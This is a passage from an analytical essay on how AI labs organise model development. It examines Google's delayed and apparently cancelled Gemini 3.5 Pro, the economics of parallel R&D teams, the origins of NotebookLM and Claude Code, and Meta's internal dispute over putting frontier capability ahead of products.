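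Executives can also waive conditions. If they drop two of the six, the original probability rises from 0.53 to 0.66. Google apparently broke promises it had made to the US government and at international summits when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google may have run the tests and skipped only the publication, but its public commitment did not delay the launch.

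A staged release postpones some of the conditions. For example, a model released only to a few cybersecurity specialists doesn't have to work in Maps. If only two of the six conditions apply to the first stage, that stage starts on time with probability 0.81. Most users still have to wait until the other four are met, so staging speeds up the announcement more than the public release.

### Google's coding tools and Gemini 3.5 Pro

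Critics of Google's structure most often cite Gemini 3.5 Pro, a flagship that the company announced and never released. Insiders say the trouble began a year earlier, in the summer of 2025. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind engineer says Google was preoccupied then with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals moved ahead in coding. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* has a similar account from a DeepMind employee who had worked on training. Both spoke anonymously, so they could be the same person. Google's choice looked good at first, as Gemini 3, released that November, beat its rivals on many benchmarks and OpenAI declared a code red of its own.

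Google already had many coding products. In August 2025, *Here's which Google AI developer tool to use for each situation* (Seroter, 2025) described six ways to build software with Gemini. Jules carried out written instructions unattended, and Gemini CLI worked in a text terminal. Gemini Code Assist worked inside a programmer's usual editor, while Firebase Studio provided a complete workspace in a browser. People could also try the newest models in AI Studio or make quick prototypes in the Gemini app. Seroter, Google Cloud's chief evangelist, admitted that the range of tools was confusing but called them complementary. Programmers sometimes want to hand over a task completely, and sometimes want to supervise an assistant or talk through a problem.

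Later that year Google added Antigravity, a platform for coding agents, after a $2.4 billion deal for people and technology from the startup Windsurf. A person quoted in The Star said that by April 2026 five units were promoting AI coding in different ways: DeepMind, Cloud, Android, Labs (which develops experimental products) and Core (which runs shared engineering systems). Some Google engineers preferred Anthropic's Claude Code. Most employees weren't allowed to use it, but three former employees said some DeepMind teams used it, including people working on Gemini.

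Google then tried to merge its coding tools. A spokesperson said in April that Kavukcuoglu and the main engineering team would unite the internal ones under Antigravity within weeks. DeepMind also formed a new coding team under Sebastian Borgeaud, a research engineer, according to a former employee. In May Google extended the merger to its public tools with *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*. Individual users lost Gemini CLI and the Code Assist editor extensions on 18 June, a date that Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms. Organisations with paid licences kept both, so Google had to keep supporting the old tools alongside the new one.

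On 19 May, at its annual developer conference, Google released 3.5 Flash and promised that Pro would follow. According to Google's *Gemini 3.5*, employees were already using Pro, and the company looked forward to releasing it "next month". Woo noted in *Google Pitches Its AI Coding Tools as the Cost-Effective Option* that Google emphasized Flash and Antigravity as an economical choice for developers and only teased a Pro model.

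In late June Google changed Gemini's training data to improve its coding. One person told Bloomberg that the results were disappointing, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Li inferred in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* that Google had partly restarted the model's development between the conference and the missed launch. The timing fits, but Google has not confirmed a restart.

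Google missed a June release date for 3.5 Pro and another in mid-July. Nolan counted three missed deadlines but gave only these two dates. Google responded in July that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and testing 3.5 Pro with partners. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) on 22 July, Pichai told investors that Pro was in testing and that pre-training had begun for Gemini 4.

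On 7 August SemiAnalysis wrote that Google had silently cancelled the model. Three days later, Nolan reported that a Google spokesperson had said it was in testing. Shao found that Google's website still listed it as "coming soon" in early September. By then the Wall Street Journal had reported that Google had scrapped the model because it improved too little on Flash, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* (2026).

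Accounts of this episode mix three causes: choosing the wrong priority, duplicating work and approving finished work slowly. A company that confuses them could easily apply the wrong remedy, such as removing approvals when it had spent a year on the wrong ability.

### Coding or wider research

There is good evidence that Google put coding first too late. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this had caused the delays, and a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and agents and said its teams were focused on that. Half a dozen current and former employees gave Axios a rival explanation, that low morale had helped to delay the models. Google rejected this, saying that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs there accepted them.

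DeepMind's leaders also differed over how much other research the lab should give up for Gemini. Under Demis Hassabis, its chief executive until August 2026, the lab studied a wider range of subjects than its rivals. Three of Cai's sources said staff under some senior leaders had unusual freedom to do research that didn't directly concern training Gemini. Brin wanted the lab to narrow its focus. In April he told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster, and he urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini.

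Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, described the choice more sharply in a post quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. He wrote that Google had to catch up in coding to compete now, whereas Hassabis thought other research mattered more for his long-term goal. One example was world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Shipper was an outsider interpreting Hassabis's beliefs, and Hassabis's allies at Google told Reuters that he did not neglect the business or focus too much on long-term science.

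Both sides have serious arguments. Coding brings in money quickly, and a company that wins at it one year gets the raw data for a better model the next, as Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg, so a lab that starts late may fall further behind. Wider research is a bet that today's methods won't be enough. Google has won such bets before. Even SemiAnalysis, in a scathing assessment of the company, acknowledges that its researchers made most of the discoveries behind current language models.

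By the spring of 2026, advocates of coding were gaining influence. Kahn reported a sense that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind than just before ChatGPT. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting protein shapes, was working on AI coding in April, according to a person familiar with the matter. He left for Anthropic in June without publicly giving a reason. Both sides had reason to feel they were losing, because coding had received too little attention in 2025 and wider research was receiving less in 2026.

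A more unified company would not necessarily have chosen better. In 2025 Google was largely united in defending search and chasing ChatGPT, the priorities the engineers now criticise. Fragmentation may still have contributed, through the disagreements among Gemini's leaders that Cai's sources described. The engineer who described the mistake to Nolan said that months pass before anyone notices such an error, and that catching up then "becomes political". Having many leaders may therefore have done more to delay the correction than to cause the original error.

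### Duplicated work and Conway's law

The overlap between Google's tools fits an argument that Melvin Conway, a computer programmer, made in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968). He argued that organisations produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". He reasoned that an organisation has to divide a large design among groups, and two parts will fit together only if the groups responsible for them agree on how the parts connect. The links within the product therefore come to resemble the links between the people. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to one compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, and three to another. The first compiler ran in five stages and the second in three.

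This idea became known as Conway's law, and researchers who test it call it the mirroring hypothesis. In a 2012 paper, Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak compared pairs of commercial and open-source programs that did the same job. The open-source developers were more loosely organised, and in every pair the parts of their program were more independent of each other, so a change to one part was less likely to affect the rest.

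The way a company is organised can affect the quality of its software as well as its structure. In a 2008 study of Microsoft's Windows Vista, Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili measured, among other things, how many engineers had worked on each component and how widely responsibility for it was spread across the company. These measures predicted which components would fail better than measures of the code itself did. In 2009 Christian Bird and colleagues found that Vista components built by teams in different places failed only slightly more often than those built in one place. On that evidence, divided responsibility is more likely to cause trouble for Google than the distance between London and California, though an operating system is very different from a language model.

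Conway's law has many exceptions. Lyra Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies for *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016) and found that the structure of a company's products usually matched the structure of the company, but open collaborative projects often lacked this match. Their contributors could work on closely connected parts without sharing an employer or an office, partly because digital tools let everyone see the whole design. Colfer and Baldwin also warned that when technology changes fast, a company organised closely around its present product may miss a better design, so its people should know more about neighbouring parts than their own work requires.

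Conway's law can help explain why Google had so many coding tools, but not why one model was late. In Li's list, DeepMind has AI Studio, Cloud has Vertex and the Android team has Android Studio. The Gemini model fits the law badly because no block of its weights belongs to Cloud or Search. Even Cohere's specialist models were merged into one set of weights.

The most plausible link between the two is data. Days after the May conference, Pichai said that Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding, partly because a lack of products for developers had left it with less coding data (Search Engine Journal, *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding*). Google already had at least half a dozen coding tools, so his explanation makes sense only if few developers were using them. If Google had put the same engineers and marketing behind a single tool in 2025, it might have attracted more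 users and learned more from them. Nobody has published figures that show how much difference this would have made to Gemini.

Having several products also gives Google more chances to find one that people like, since companies are still working out how to use AI for programming. Google told Bloomberg that its internal coding tools had seen "tremendous adoption" and were speeding up its work on models, but its decision to merge them better shows what it thought of the overlap. Pro missed its dates in June and July even though the merger was under way. This is weak evidence against the critics, because merging tools could hardly have improved a model's training data within a few weeks.

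### Slow approval

Bureaucracy is the most common complaint about Google, but there is little evidence that it delayed 3.5 Pro. The four sources who told Cai that bureaucracy slowed releases were describing the company in general, as were the employees who spoke to Kahn. None of these people, nor Bloomberg's sources, named an approval that a finished 3.5 Pro was waiting for. The closest example to a veto came from former employees, who told Bloomberg that some engineers had slowed Brin's push for AI use within Google because they thought people should write all important code themselves.

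The specific accounts of the delay all concern the model's quality. According to them, it fell short of internal goals in coding, a change of data gave disappointing results, and the improvement on Flash was too small. Pichai also gave a technical explanation. He told investors in July that the next generation of frontier models needed "much larger base models" (the products of pre-training), according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*. On this point, his account agrees with what unnamed employees told reporters.

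People inside Google were using Pro by 19 May, but it never reached the public. The change of training data in late June suggests that researchers were still trying to improve the model, although the dates alone could make it look to an outsider as if it were finished and stuck in review. Internal use shows that a model runs and is worth trying, but not that anyone considers it ready to sell.

Google's Flash models are the best evidence against blaming approvals for slow releases, because they launched quickly despite whatever approvals Google requires. On the day Google announced 3.5 Flash, it made the model the default in the Gemini app and in Search's AI Mode worldwide, and opened it to developers and businesses. That launch required cooperation from many of the units said to slow releases. Three more Flash models followed by early September. Goldman noted that Gemini 3 had reached Search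 just as fast.

Flash models may be a special case because they take fewer resources to change, while a team working on Pro has to win more arguments to get the resources it needs. If so, competition for compute is what slows Pro, and removing approvals would do little to speed it up.

The critics have a better argument about how a company decides that a model is good enough. Somebody at Google judged that Pro's improvement on Flash was too small. If Cloud wants better coding, Search wants faster answers and finance wants lower costs, a model could satisfy two of them and still not be judged good enough. Outsiders don't know how Google set its standard for Pro or how many units had a say in it. The standard may also have been sensible, because a Pro model that barely beat Flash could have met the June deadline but disappointed customers who paid extra for it.

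Slow approval explains the delay of Google's early chatbots much better than it explains the problems with 3.5 Pro. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google would not allow its release for fear of disrupting the core business. Siegler thinks Google's main problem has since changed from timidity to bureaucracy. The accounts of 3.5 Pro suggest instead that Google went from holding back chatbots that already worked to announcing a date, in 2026, for a model that its researchers then couldn't make good enough.

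## The view that internal competition produces better models

Defenders of internal competition regard some of the duplicated work that critics blame on bureaucracy as insurance when nobody knows in advance which version will succeed. A company with two teams trying different approaches may still have a product if one approach turns out to be wrong, whereas a single failed plan would leave it with nothing to release.

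The classic argument for this kind of insurance comes from military aircraft development. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a 1959 RAND Corporation memo, Richard Nelson asked when the US Air Force should pay several teams to work on the same problem. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the whole system's cost. Nelson argued that the early work also had to reduce the uncertainty substantially, because otherwise the buyer would be no better at choosing after paying for it. He developed this reasoning in a 1961 paper on uncertainty and learning. Early estimates of a design's cost and performance are often badly wrong, so a buyer can start several designs and choose after learning from them.

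The number of competing prototypes a company should build depends heavily on what each one costs. Suppose prototype scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A company that keeps only its best prototype can expect a score of about 65.6 if it builds two, 68.5 if it builds three, and 70.3 if it builds four. If each prototype costs as much as two points of quality are worth, the company should build three. At six points, it should build only one. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the gain from each extra prototype, so competition suits the problems people understand least, where results vary most.

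### When a second team helps

Sometimes only success or failure matters, as when a team has to match a rival's coding model. If two teams work independently and each has a 0.5 probability of success, both fail with probability 0.25, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.75.

The argument for internal competition assumes that the company has enough chips and researchers for a second team as strong as the first. A company short of them usually has to divide what it has. If one full-strength team has a 0.5 chance of success and dividing resources cuts each team's chance to 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which is hardly better. At 0.25 each, the chance falls to 0.44, and the company would have done better with one team. The break-even point is about 0.29 each.

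If each half-sized team has a 0.25 chance of success, splitting is worse than keeping one team with a 0.5 chance. Both teams succeed about 6% of the time, when the company needs only one success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.44. Splitting helps only if a team with half the resources keeps clearly more than half the chance. It does under the square-root rule used earlier for coding and chat, which gives each team a chance of 0.35 and the pair 0.58. But if the work needs a minimum amount of compute, two half-sized teams may have no chance.

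Shared mistakes weaken the case further. Suppose a flaw that ruins both teams' work, such as bad training data, has a 20% chance of occurring, and each team's overall chance of success is still 50%. Each team must then succeed 62.5% of the time when the flaw is absent. The chance that at least one team succeeds falls from 75% to 0.8 × (1 − 0.375²), or about 69%. For the two weaker teams, with a 30% chance each, it falls from 51% to 49%, which eliminates their small advantage over a single team.

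Teams inside one company are likely to make many of the same mistakes because they use the same data and chips and often listen to the same executives. Google's overlapping coding tools relied mainly on Gemini, so they offered little protection if Gemini was weak at coding. If the candidates that Google reportedly discarded for Gemini 3.5 Pro all had the same gap in their coding data, building more candidates would not have helped much.

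Keeping the teams apart makes their mistakes more independent, but it also stops them from learning from each other. A company could instead try one approach first and start another only if it fails. If each approach has a 0.5 chance of success, this also gives a 0.75 chance that one works, and it requires an average of 1.5 attempts instead of two. But it can take twice as long, which matters to a lab whose rivals release new models every few months. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) returned to Nelson's problem and found that combining parallel and sequential attempts was more profitable. He also found that more approaches deserve support when the possible benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to work.

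### NotebookLM and its rival inside Google

Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents that a user provides and can turn them into a podcast-style conversation. According to Yang's account of the team, it began in 2022 as one engineer's work on a tool called "Talk to Small Corpus". Raiza Martin, its product manager, told Sequoia Capital that it was originally a "20 percent project", Google's term for work that employees do alongside their main jobs. *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025), a history published by Google, quotes an early team member as saying that four to five people built the first prototype in six weeks, working part-time.

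Google opened NotebookLM to a small group of American users in July 2023, as announced in *Introducing NotebookLM* (Martin and Johnson, 2023). By then the team was Martin, a designer, the author Steven Johnson and five engineers. They worked in Google's experimental Labs unit and had already clashed with Workspace, the unit that runs Gmail and Docs. Four people with knowledge of the dispute told The Information that Workspace employees thought NotebookLM would conflict with their plans for existing apps, and one of them said that Workspace employees had tried to shut it down. The clash is therefore better supported than the shutdown attempt. Gartenberg mentions neither, and Pichai publicly praised the "small, dedicated team" behind the product.

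Workspace's objection had some merit. Two Google products for writing and thinking about documents could confuse customers, and Workspace would have to deal with some of that confusion. But its managers also stood to lose users and attention, which made them poor judges of whether a competitor should survive. It helped that NotebookLM's team belonged to a different unit.

In *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, Woodward (July 2026) reported that the product had more than 30 million users and was used by over 600,000 organisations. These are Google's own figures, but even a much smaller number would have justified the prototype. The figures don't show whether the rivalry made NotebookLM better, or whether Workspace could have reached as many people by adding similar features to Docs.

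NotebookLM is weaker evidence that competition improves models. The team built it on language models that Google already had, so it never competed with Gemini. But it helped Google learn more about what those models could do. The team had planned to offer its podcast feature in four new languages, but its request led DeepMind's researchers to discover that the models worked in many more, an ability nobody had been using. Google eventually supported over 80.

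### How Claude Code began

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, joined the company in September 2024. He worked in Labs, an experimental group that had started that year with two people, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Makes Leadership Changes for Labs Expansion*. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny said Anthropic had already decided that any product it built should involve coding, partly because this would help it make better coding models. Nobody knew what the product should look like. Most coding assistants at the time worked inside a programmer's editor.

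Cherny wanted to learn how Anthropic's programming interface worked, so he spent a couple of days building "the cheapest possible thing", a program that ran in a text terminal and needed no interface design. One early version could tell him what music he was listening to by writing a small piece of code, which surprised him. Meanwhile, one colleague built MCP, a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data, another built a feature called Skills, and two more worked on a desktop app. Cherny said they had no idea whether these projects would work.

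They weren't really competing with one another, because each did a different job. Claude Code's closest rival was an older internal tool called Clide, which Cherny described in Every's *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2025). Clide took about a minute to start and several more to finish a simple task, but it worked, and Cherny began to wonder whether programmers needed an editor at all. He then set out to make "a little Clide" of his own. Clide apparently helped Claude Code more as an example than as a competitor.

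It spread from the people sitting near Cherny to much of the company. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny recalls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him whether he was forcing engineers to use it. According to Platformer's introduction, a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal version on its first day, but Cherny describes growth over several weeks, perhaps because he was thinking of an earlier prototype.

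"There was no master plan," Cherny said in *Claude Code*, a May 2025 Latent Space interview. The original team had only three people, and Anthropic wanted signs of demand before adding many more. Cherny gave this account before Claude Code became a huge business, so it is less likely to reflect the tendency of successful inventors to exaggerate how accidental their success was. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* said Claude Code had grown from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months.

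Claude Code has a stronger connection to better models than NotebookLM does. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), a report of a talk, says that Cherny's team looked for products that could generate the signals needed to improve Anthropic's models. Researchers at the company also used Claude Code in their own work. A small product experiment could plausibly help the next model in either way, although Cherny and his colleagues did not quantify the benefit. Anthropic had also already chosen coding as its capability priority, and it let staff experiment with the form of the product without changing that priority.

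### Experiments, training runs and when to stop

A failed terminal program wastes a few days, while a failed frontier training run can waste up to $400 million, by the analyst's estimate given earlier, along with chips that the company can't quickly replace. As Nelson would advise, AI labs mostly test ideas in small experiments before starting a large run. This works only to the extent that small experiments predict results at full scale. When they don't, the lab learns which approach is best only after paying for the large run.

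Still, Nelson thought it could sometimes make sense to develop several complete systems and buy only the best, and one argument for doing so applies to AI. Saving 5% of the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI spent on serving in 2025 would pay for a $400 million training run, so a second run could be worthwhile if it had a good chance of producing an equally capable model that was much cheaper to serve. But chips are limited as well as money, and if the second run takes chips from the first, both models may fall below the frontier.

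Competing only in post-training is a cheaper compromise. Teams can start from the same pre-trained model, try different data or rewards, and compare the results. The resulting models share any weakness in the original, but the developer pays for pre-training only once.

A company should stop the weaker effort when its resources would do more good elsewhere. Suppose that at a review the stronger team has a 0.7 chance of success and the weaker team 0.2. If their outcomes are independent, the weaker team adds only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the chance that at least one succeeds, because it matters only when the other fails. If success is worth $100 million, letting the weaker team finish is worth up to $6 million. But if its people and chips could raise the stronger team's chance from 0.7 to 0.8, a gain of 0.1, the company should move them even if the weaker team costs nothing extra to run.

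Managers rarely know these probabilities, and the head of the weaker team has a strong incentive to dispute them. Anthropic has tried to make ending projects routine. *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by Mike Krieger of Labs, describes reviews every two weeks at which each project continues, changes direction or closes. Krieger said some projects had closed in almost every cycle. The person leading a project usually doesn't manage the others working on it, so those people keep their managers when it ends. This should reduce the lobbying that Milgrom and Roberts worried about, because nobody loses a department. Two-week reviews suit products that colleagues can try within days, but they would come far too early for many research ideas.

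Parallel teams create a different problem when their projects succeed, because users have to connect the products. Krieger acknowledged that work didn't move well enough between Anthropic's chat, coding and office products. Someone who had planned a program in Cowork, the office product, might have to ask it for a paragraph to paste into Claude Code.

### The projects nobody hears about

Sceptics can fairly object that NotebookLM and Claude Code are famous because they succeeded, while abandoned prototypes get little attention. The two stories show that small internal projects can produce hits, but not how often they do. *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021), from the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, reports that the vast majority of business ideas produce no positive results when companies test them properly. AI products may do better or worse, but there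 is no obvious reason to expect most of them to work.

Cheap experiments can be worthwhile even if most of them fail. Suppose 100 small projects produce two successes, while five large, centrally planned projects produce one. The planned projects succeed ten times as often, but if each costs 50 times as much as a small one, their cost per success is five times as high. A fair comparison requires the number and cost of all the attempts, which the public accounts of Google's and Anthropic's experimental units don't include.

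Some of the missing projects may also have deserved to survive. If Workspace had managed to close NotebookLM in 2023, anyone counting failures would have recorded it as a bad idea. Closing a project can also be hard on the people involved. Krieger opened one meeting about ending a Labs project by saying he was sad and frustrated that it hadn't worked.

Survivorship bias is a much more serious objection to competing full training runs than to competing prototypes. Ten failed prototypes of NotebookLM's size would have taken less than three years of one person's work, while ten failed frontier runs could cost $4 billion.

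## The view that frontier capability should come before product needs

A company that can train only one or two frontier models at a time has to decide whose needs the next model should meet. In autumn 2025, Meta's new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, reportedly argued that the company should match the best models from OpenAI and Google before turning to products. Chief product officer Chris Cox and chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth reportedly wanted the next model to help Meta's apps and advertising sooner.

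The argument for Wang's order of priorities is that a weak model limits every product built on it. Meta wants AI in WhatsApp, in its smart glasses and in the tools it sells to advertisers. Redesigning the WhatsApp screen won't help if the model misunderstands a question. A better model improves all of these products at once, while tuning the model for Instagram's feed mostly helps Instagram.

Whether it pays to put frontier capability first depends on how much product work the company has to repeat when a new model arrives. Suppose one group needs three months to adapt a model to Meta's products and nine months to train a much better model. Once adapted, the current model would earn $10 million a month and the better one $50 million. If the group adapts the current model first, it finishes training the better one in month 12 and adapting it in month 15. By then, the current model has earned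 $120 million over 12 months. If the group trains the better model first, the adapted version is ready in month 12 and earns $150 million over the next three months. Wang's order earns more in this example only because the better model earns more than four times as much per month as the current one.

If all of the product work carries over to the new model, the group that adapts first also has its better product ready in month 12, and it has earned $90 million by then. In practice, a company that switches models loses the changes it made to the old model's weights but keeps the app's design and what it has learned about what users ask for. Wang's argument is therefore much stronger against tuning a weak model than against building products around one.

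### A small lab beside the chief executive's office

Wang had co-founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. In April 2025, after a disappointing Llama release, Mark Zuckerberg called him for advice, and two days later Wang sent a long memo. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the memo's first principle was that Meta needed a few very good researchers rather than many, and that its second was a willingness to start again. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang.

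Zuckerberg told staff that Meta Superintelligence Labs would contain all the existing foundations, product and research teams, plus a new lab for the next generation of models (*Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*). This replaced the structure Cox had announced a month earlier, and Cox no longer oversaw the AI division, according to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). Further changes followed in August. Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, reported a plan for four groups, including the new lab, by then called TBD Lab, for "to be determined". In a memo to staff quoted in The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Wang described the lab as "a small team" for training and scaling large models.

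The lab worked in a closed-off space next to Zuckerberg's office. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that Zuckerberg wanted to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy (Tan, 2025, *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*). The Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* (June 2026) reported that the lab had about 100 researchers and that entry required a special badge. CNBC's sources said the lab's members didn't use the internal social network where Meta employees share their work.

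Zuckerberg has since given a technical reason for keeping the team small. 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse* reports that he said in September 2026 that he had organised the Llama team like the advertising and Instagram recommendation teams, with hundreds or thousands of people working in parallel. He had concluded that training a language model takes a small group that works closely together. This is plausible because many teams can each test a small change to a recommender system, while everyone working on a language model has to fit their changes into the same weights.

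Hiring only stars also has risks. Fortune (2025) cited a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in which results became slightly worse once a team had too many top performers. Stock analysts do very different work from AI researchers. TBD Lab did lose some recruits, though, including Ruoming Pang, who left for OpenAI after seven months.

### The dispute of autumn 2025

The main source for the dispute is Tan's report, whose central claim Keegan and Molla summarise in *Meta training its new AI using rival models*. According to unnamed sources, Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to focus on training the new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang replied that the team should catch up with OpenAI and Google before focusing on products.

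The argument was partly about the company's purpose. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), another summary of newspaper reporting, says that TBD Lab's researchers hoped to build "godlike" superintelligence and saw many Meta executives as interested only in social media. Six months later, people familiar with leadership discussions gave the Financial Times a similar account, in which Wang put the models first while some other leaders worried more about releasing products quickly. The split is more credible because two newspapers reported it, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

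The accounts agree less about money. Tan reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from the proposed budget of Reality Labs, his division for smart glasses and virtual reality, to fund Wang's team. Slashdot notes that Meta disputed this. Keegan and Molla report that Meta said the next year's budget wasn't final, which is a weaker reply because a draft could have included the cut even if the final budget didn't.

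Meta had also responded to earlier reports of cuts at Reality Labs. In a statement quoted in UploadVR's *Meta CTO Responds To The Speculation*, it said it was moving some of the division's money from the metaverse to glasses and other wearables and planned no broader changes. If that was accurate, the savings were not going to Wang. In January, Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Jobs at Company's Reality Labs Division* (2026) described the job cuts as part of the same shift towards wearables, but nobody has shown publicly where the money went.

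The $2 billion, if Meta did move it, would equal only about 1.5% of the $130 billion to $145 billion the company expects to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. A transfer of that size would have mattered far more to Reality Labs than to the lab's supply of chips. Every other manager would also have learned from it whose project came first.

The researchers' compute was also in dispute. Meta had attracted them with huge bonuses and the promise of vast computing resources, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, a Financial Times report from August 2025. The newspaper had by then heard a complaint about the promised compute, which Meta denied. Meta's favourite measure, compute per researcher, can't show whether the researchers got what they were promised. It rises when a company dismisses researchers, and Meta cut 600 jobs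 from Wang's organisation that October. A team of 100 could also have more chips per person than any rival and still wait months for enough chips to start a large training run.

Wang didn't fully control those chips. CNBC's sources said that Aparna Ramani, an engineering executive who had been at Meta for nearly a decade, oversaw how the organisation's compute was divided. The lab was well protected from Cox and Bosworth, but apparently less so from Zuckerberg. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that he was taking part in the lab's daily work. Wang privately called Zuckerberg's control "suffocating" and complained that it slowed the team, according to NDTV's account of another Financial Times report.

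### The case for products

Bosworth has since told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that "the model itself isn't the value." He argues that a company can rent a good model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, as Meta does, but not a product that people want to use every day. He thinks many everyday tasks don't need the most capable model, so a company should keep an expensive one for hard problems and use cheaper, faster models derived from it for the rest.

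He gave the example of an AI agent he had built for himself and his wife in a WhatsApp chat. He uses it all the time, but she never does, and instead asks him to do things, which he then asks the agent to do. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't by itself give her a reason to change her habits. On this view, a lab that waits until its model reaches the frontier will discover such problems a year late.

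The product executives could also point out that Meta's existing products fund the research. Meta's annual sales were above $160 billion in late 2025, almost all from advertising, and were growing by more than 20% a year. An extra 1% in sales would bring in $1.6 billion a year before costs, equal to the cost of four frontier training runs at the $400 million estimated for Google. Investors took a similar view. Fortune (2025) reported in August that analysts saw superintelligence as a means to better products, more engagement and more advertising.

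In an interview that Witman reports, Wang recalled that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025 to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Advertising revenue could fund Wang's patient approach only as long as investors accepted the spending.

But the advertising business didn't necessarily need Wang's model. It already had Gem, a model that recommends advertisements, which Nvidia's chief executive credited with an improvement in Meta's results in the second quarter of 2025. If Gem could keep improving separately, having TBD Lab work on advertising too would have been a poor use of researchers Meta had hired to catch up with OpenAI.

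Renting also has a weakness, which Google had shown a month before Bosworth's interview by capping Meta's use of Gemini. Bosworth accepted that having its own competitive model gives Meta a "backstop on how much rent somebody can charge you". He called having a state-of-the-art model "super important" and praised Wang, so by then he and Wang disagreed less about whether Meta needed a frontier model than about how much Meta could achieve with one.

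Meta had also tried putting a product first. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, using models from two outside companies, Black Forest Labs and Midjourney. Former employees and creators told CNBC that Meta had rushed it out without important features, such as lip-synced speech. The app that carried Vibes had fewer downloads than OpenAI's rival app, Sora. Wang's supporters could argue that lip-syncing depends on the model and that product design could not have supplied it, while Bosworth's could answer that Meta released Vibes too early, regardless of the model.

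### Muse Spark and the people who supplied its data

TBD Lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it competitive but not dominant. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, while the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult test of health questions, it scored 42.8%, higher than all of them. Meta published these scores itself, and a year earlier it had used special unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise that model's results.

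Meta admitted that Muse Spark was behind in coding and long agent tasks. Several employees told the Financial Times that colleagues who tested it on software work still preferred Anthropic's Claude. One former employee said that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar". Meta defended the model as small by design and said the lab was using it to check its methods before training larger ones. Muse Spark was a respectable first step for a lab created to catch up, though it was behind in coding, the ability that mattered most to its competitors.

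The lab relied more on existing models than Wang had hoped. People familiar with the project told the Financial Times that efforts to write entirely new training software had run into difficulty, and that Muse Spark used some code and data from Llama 4. Meta said it had rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up in nine months, and Wang's description of the model as developed "from scratch" annoyed people who felt he had ignored the Llama team's work. The lab had also been training on the output of openly available models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keegan and Molla summarise.

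Muse Spark powered the Meta AI assistant at launch, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its glasses within weeks. Outside the company, only selected partners got access. Wang's plan to build the model first and adapt it afterwards therefore left little time between the two steps, and the product teams didn't have to wait for a model that beat its rivals.

Bosworth gained an AI organisation of his own in March 2026, when Meta created an applied AI engineering unit under Maher Saba, who reported to him. An internal memo described its work as "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Kahn notes that many people saw the unit as Zuckerberg's hedge, a way to keep product-focused work going while Wang pursued superintelligence. The unit also put into practice the product executives' argument that a lab needs a steady supply of examples showing where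 its model fails.

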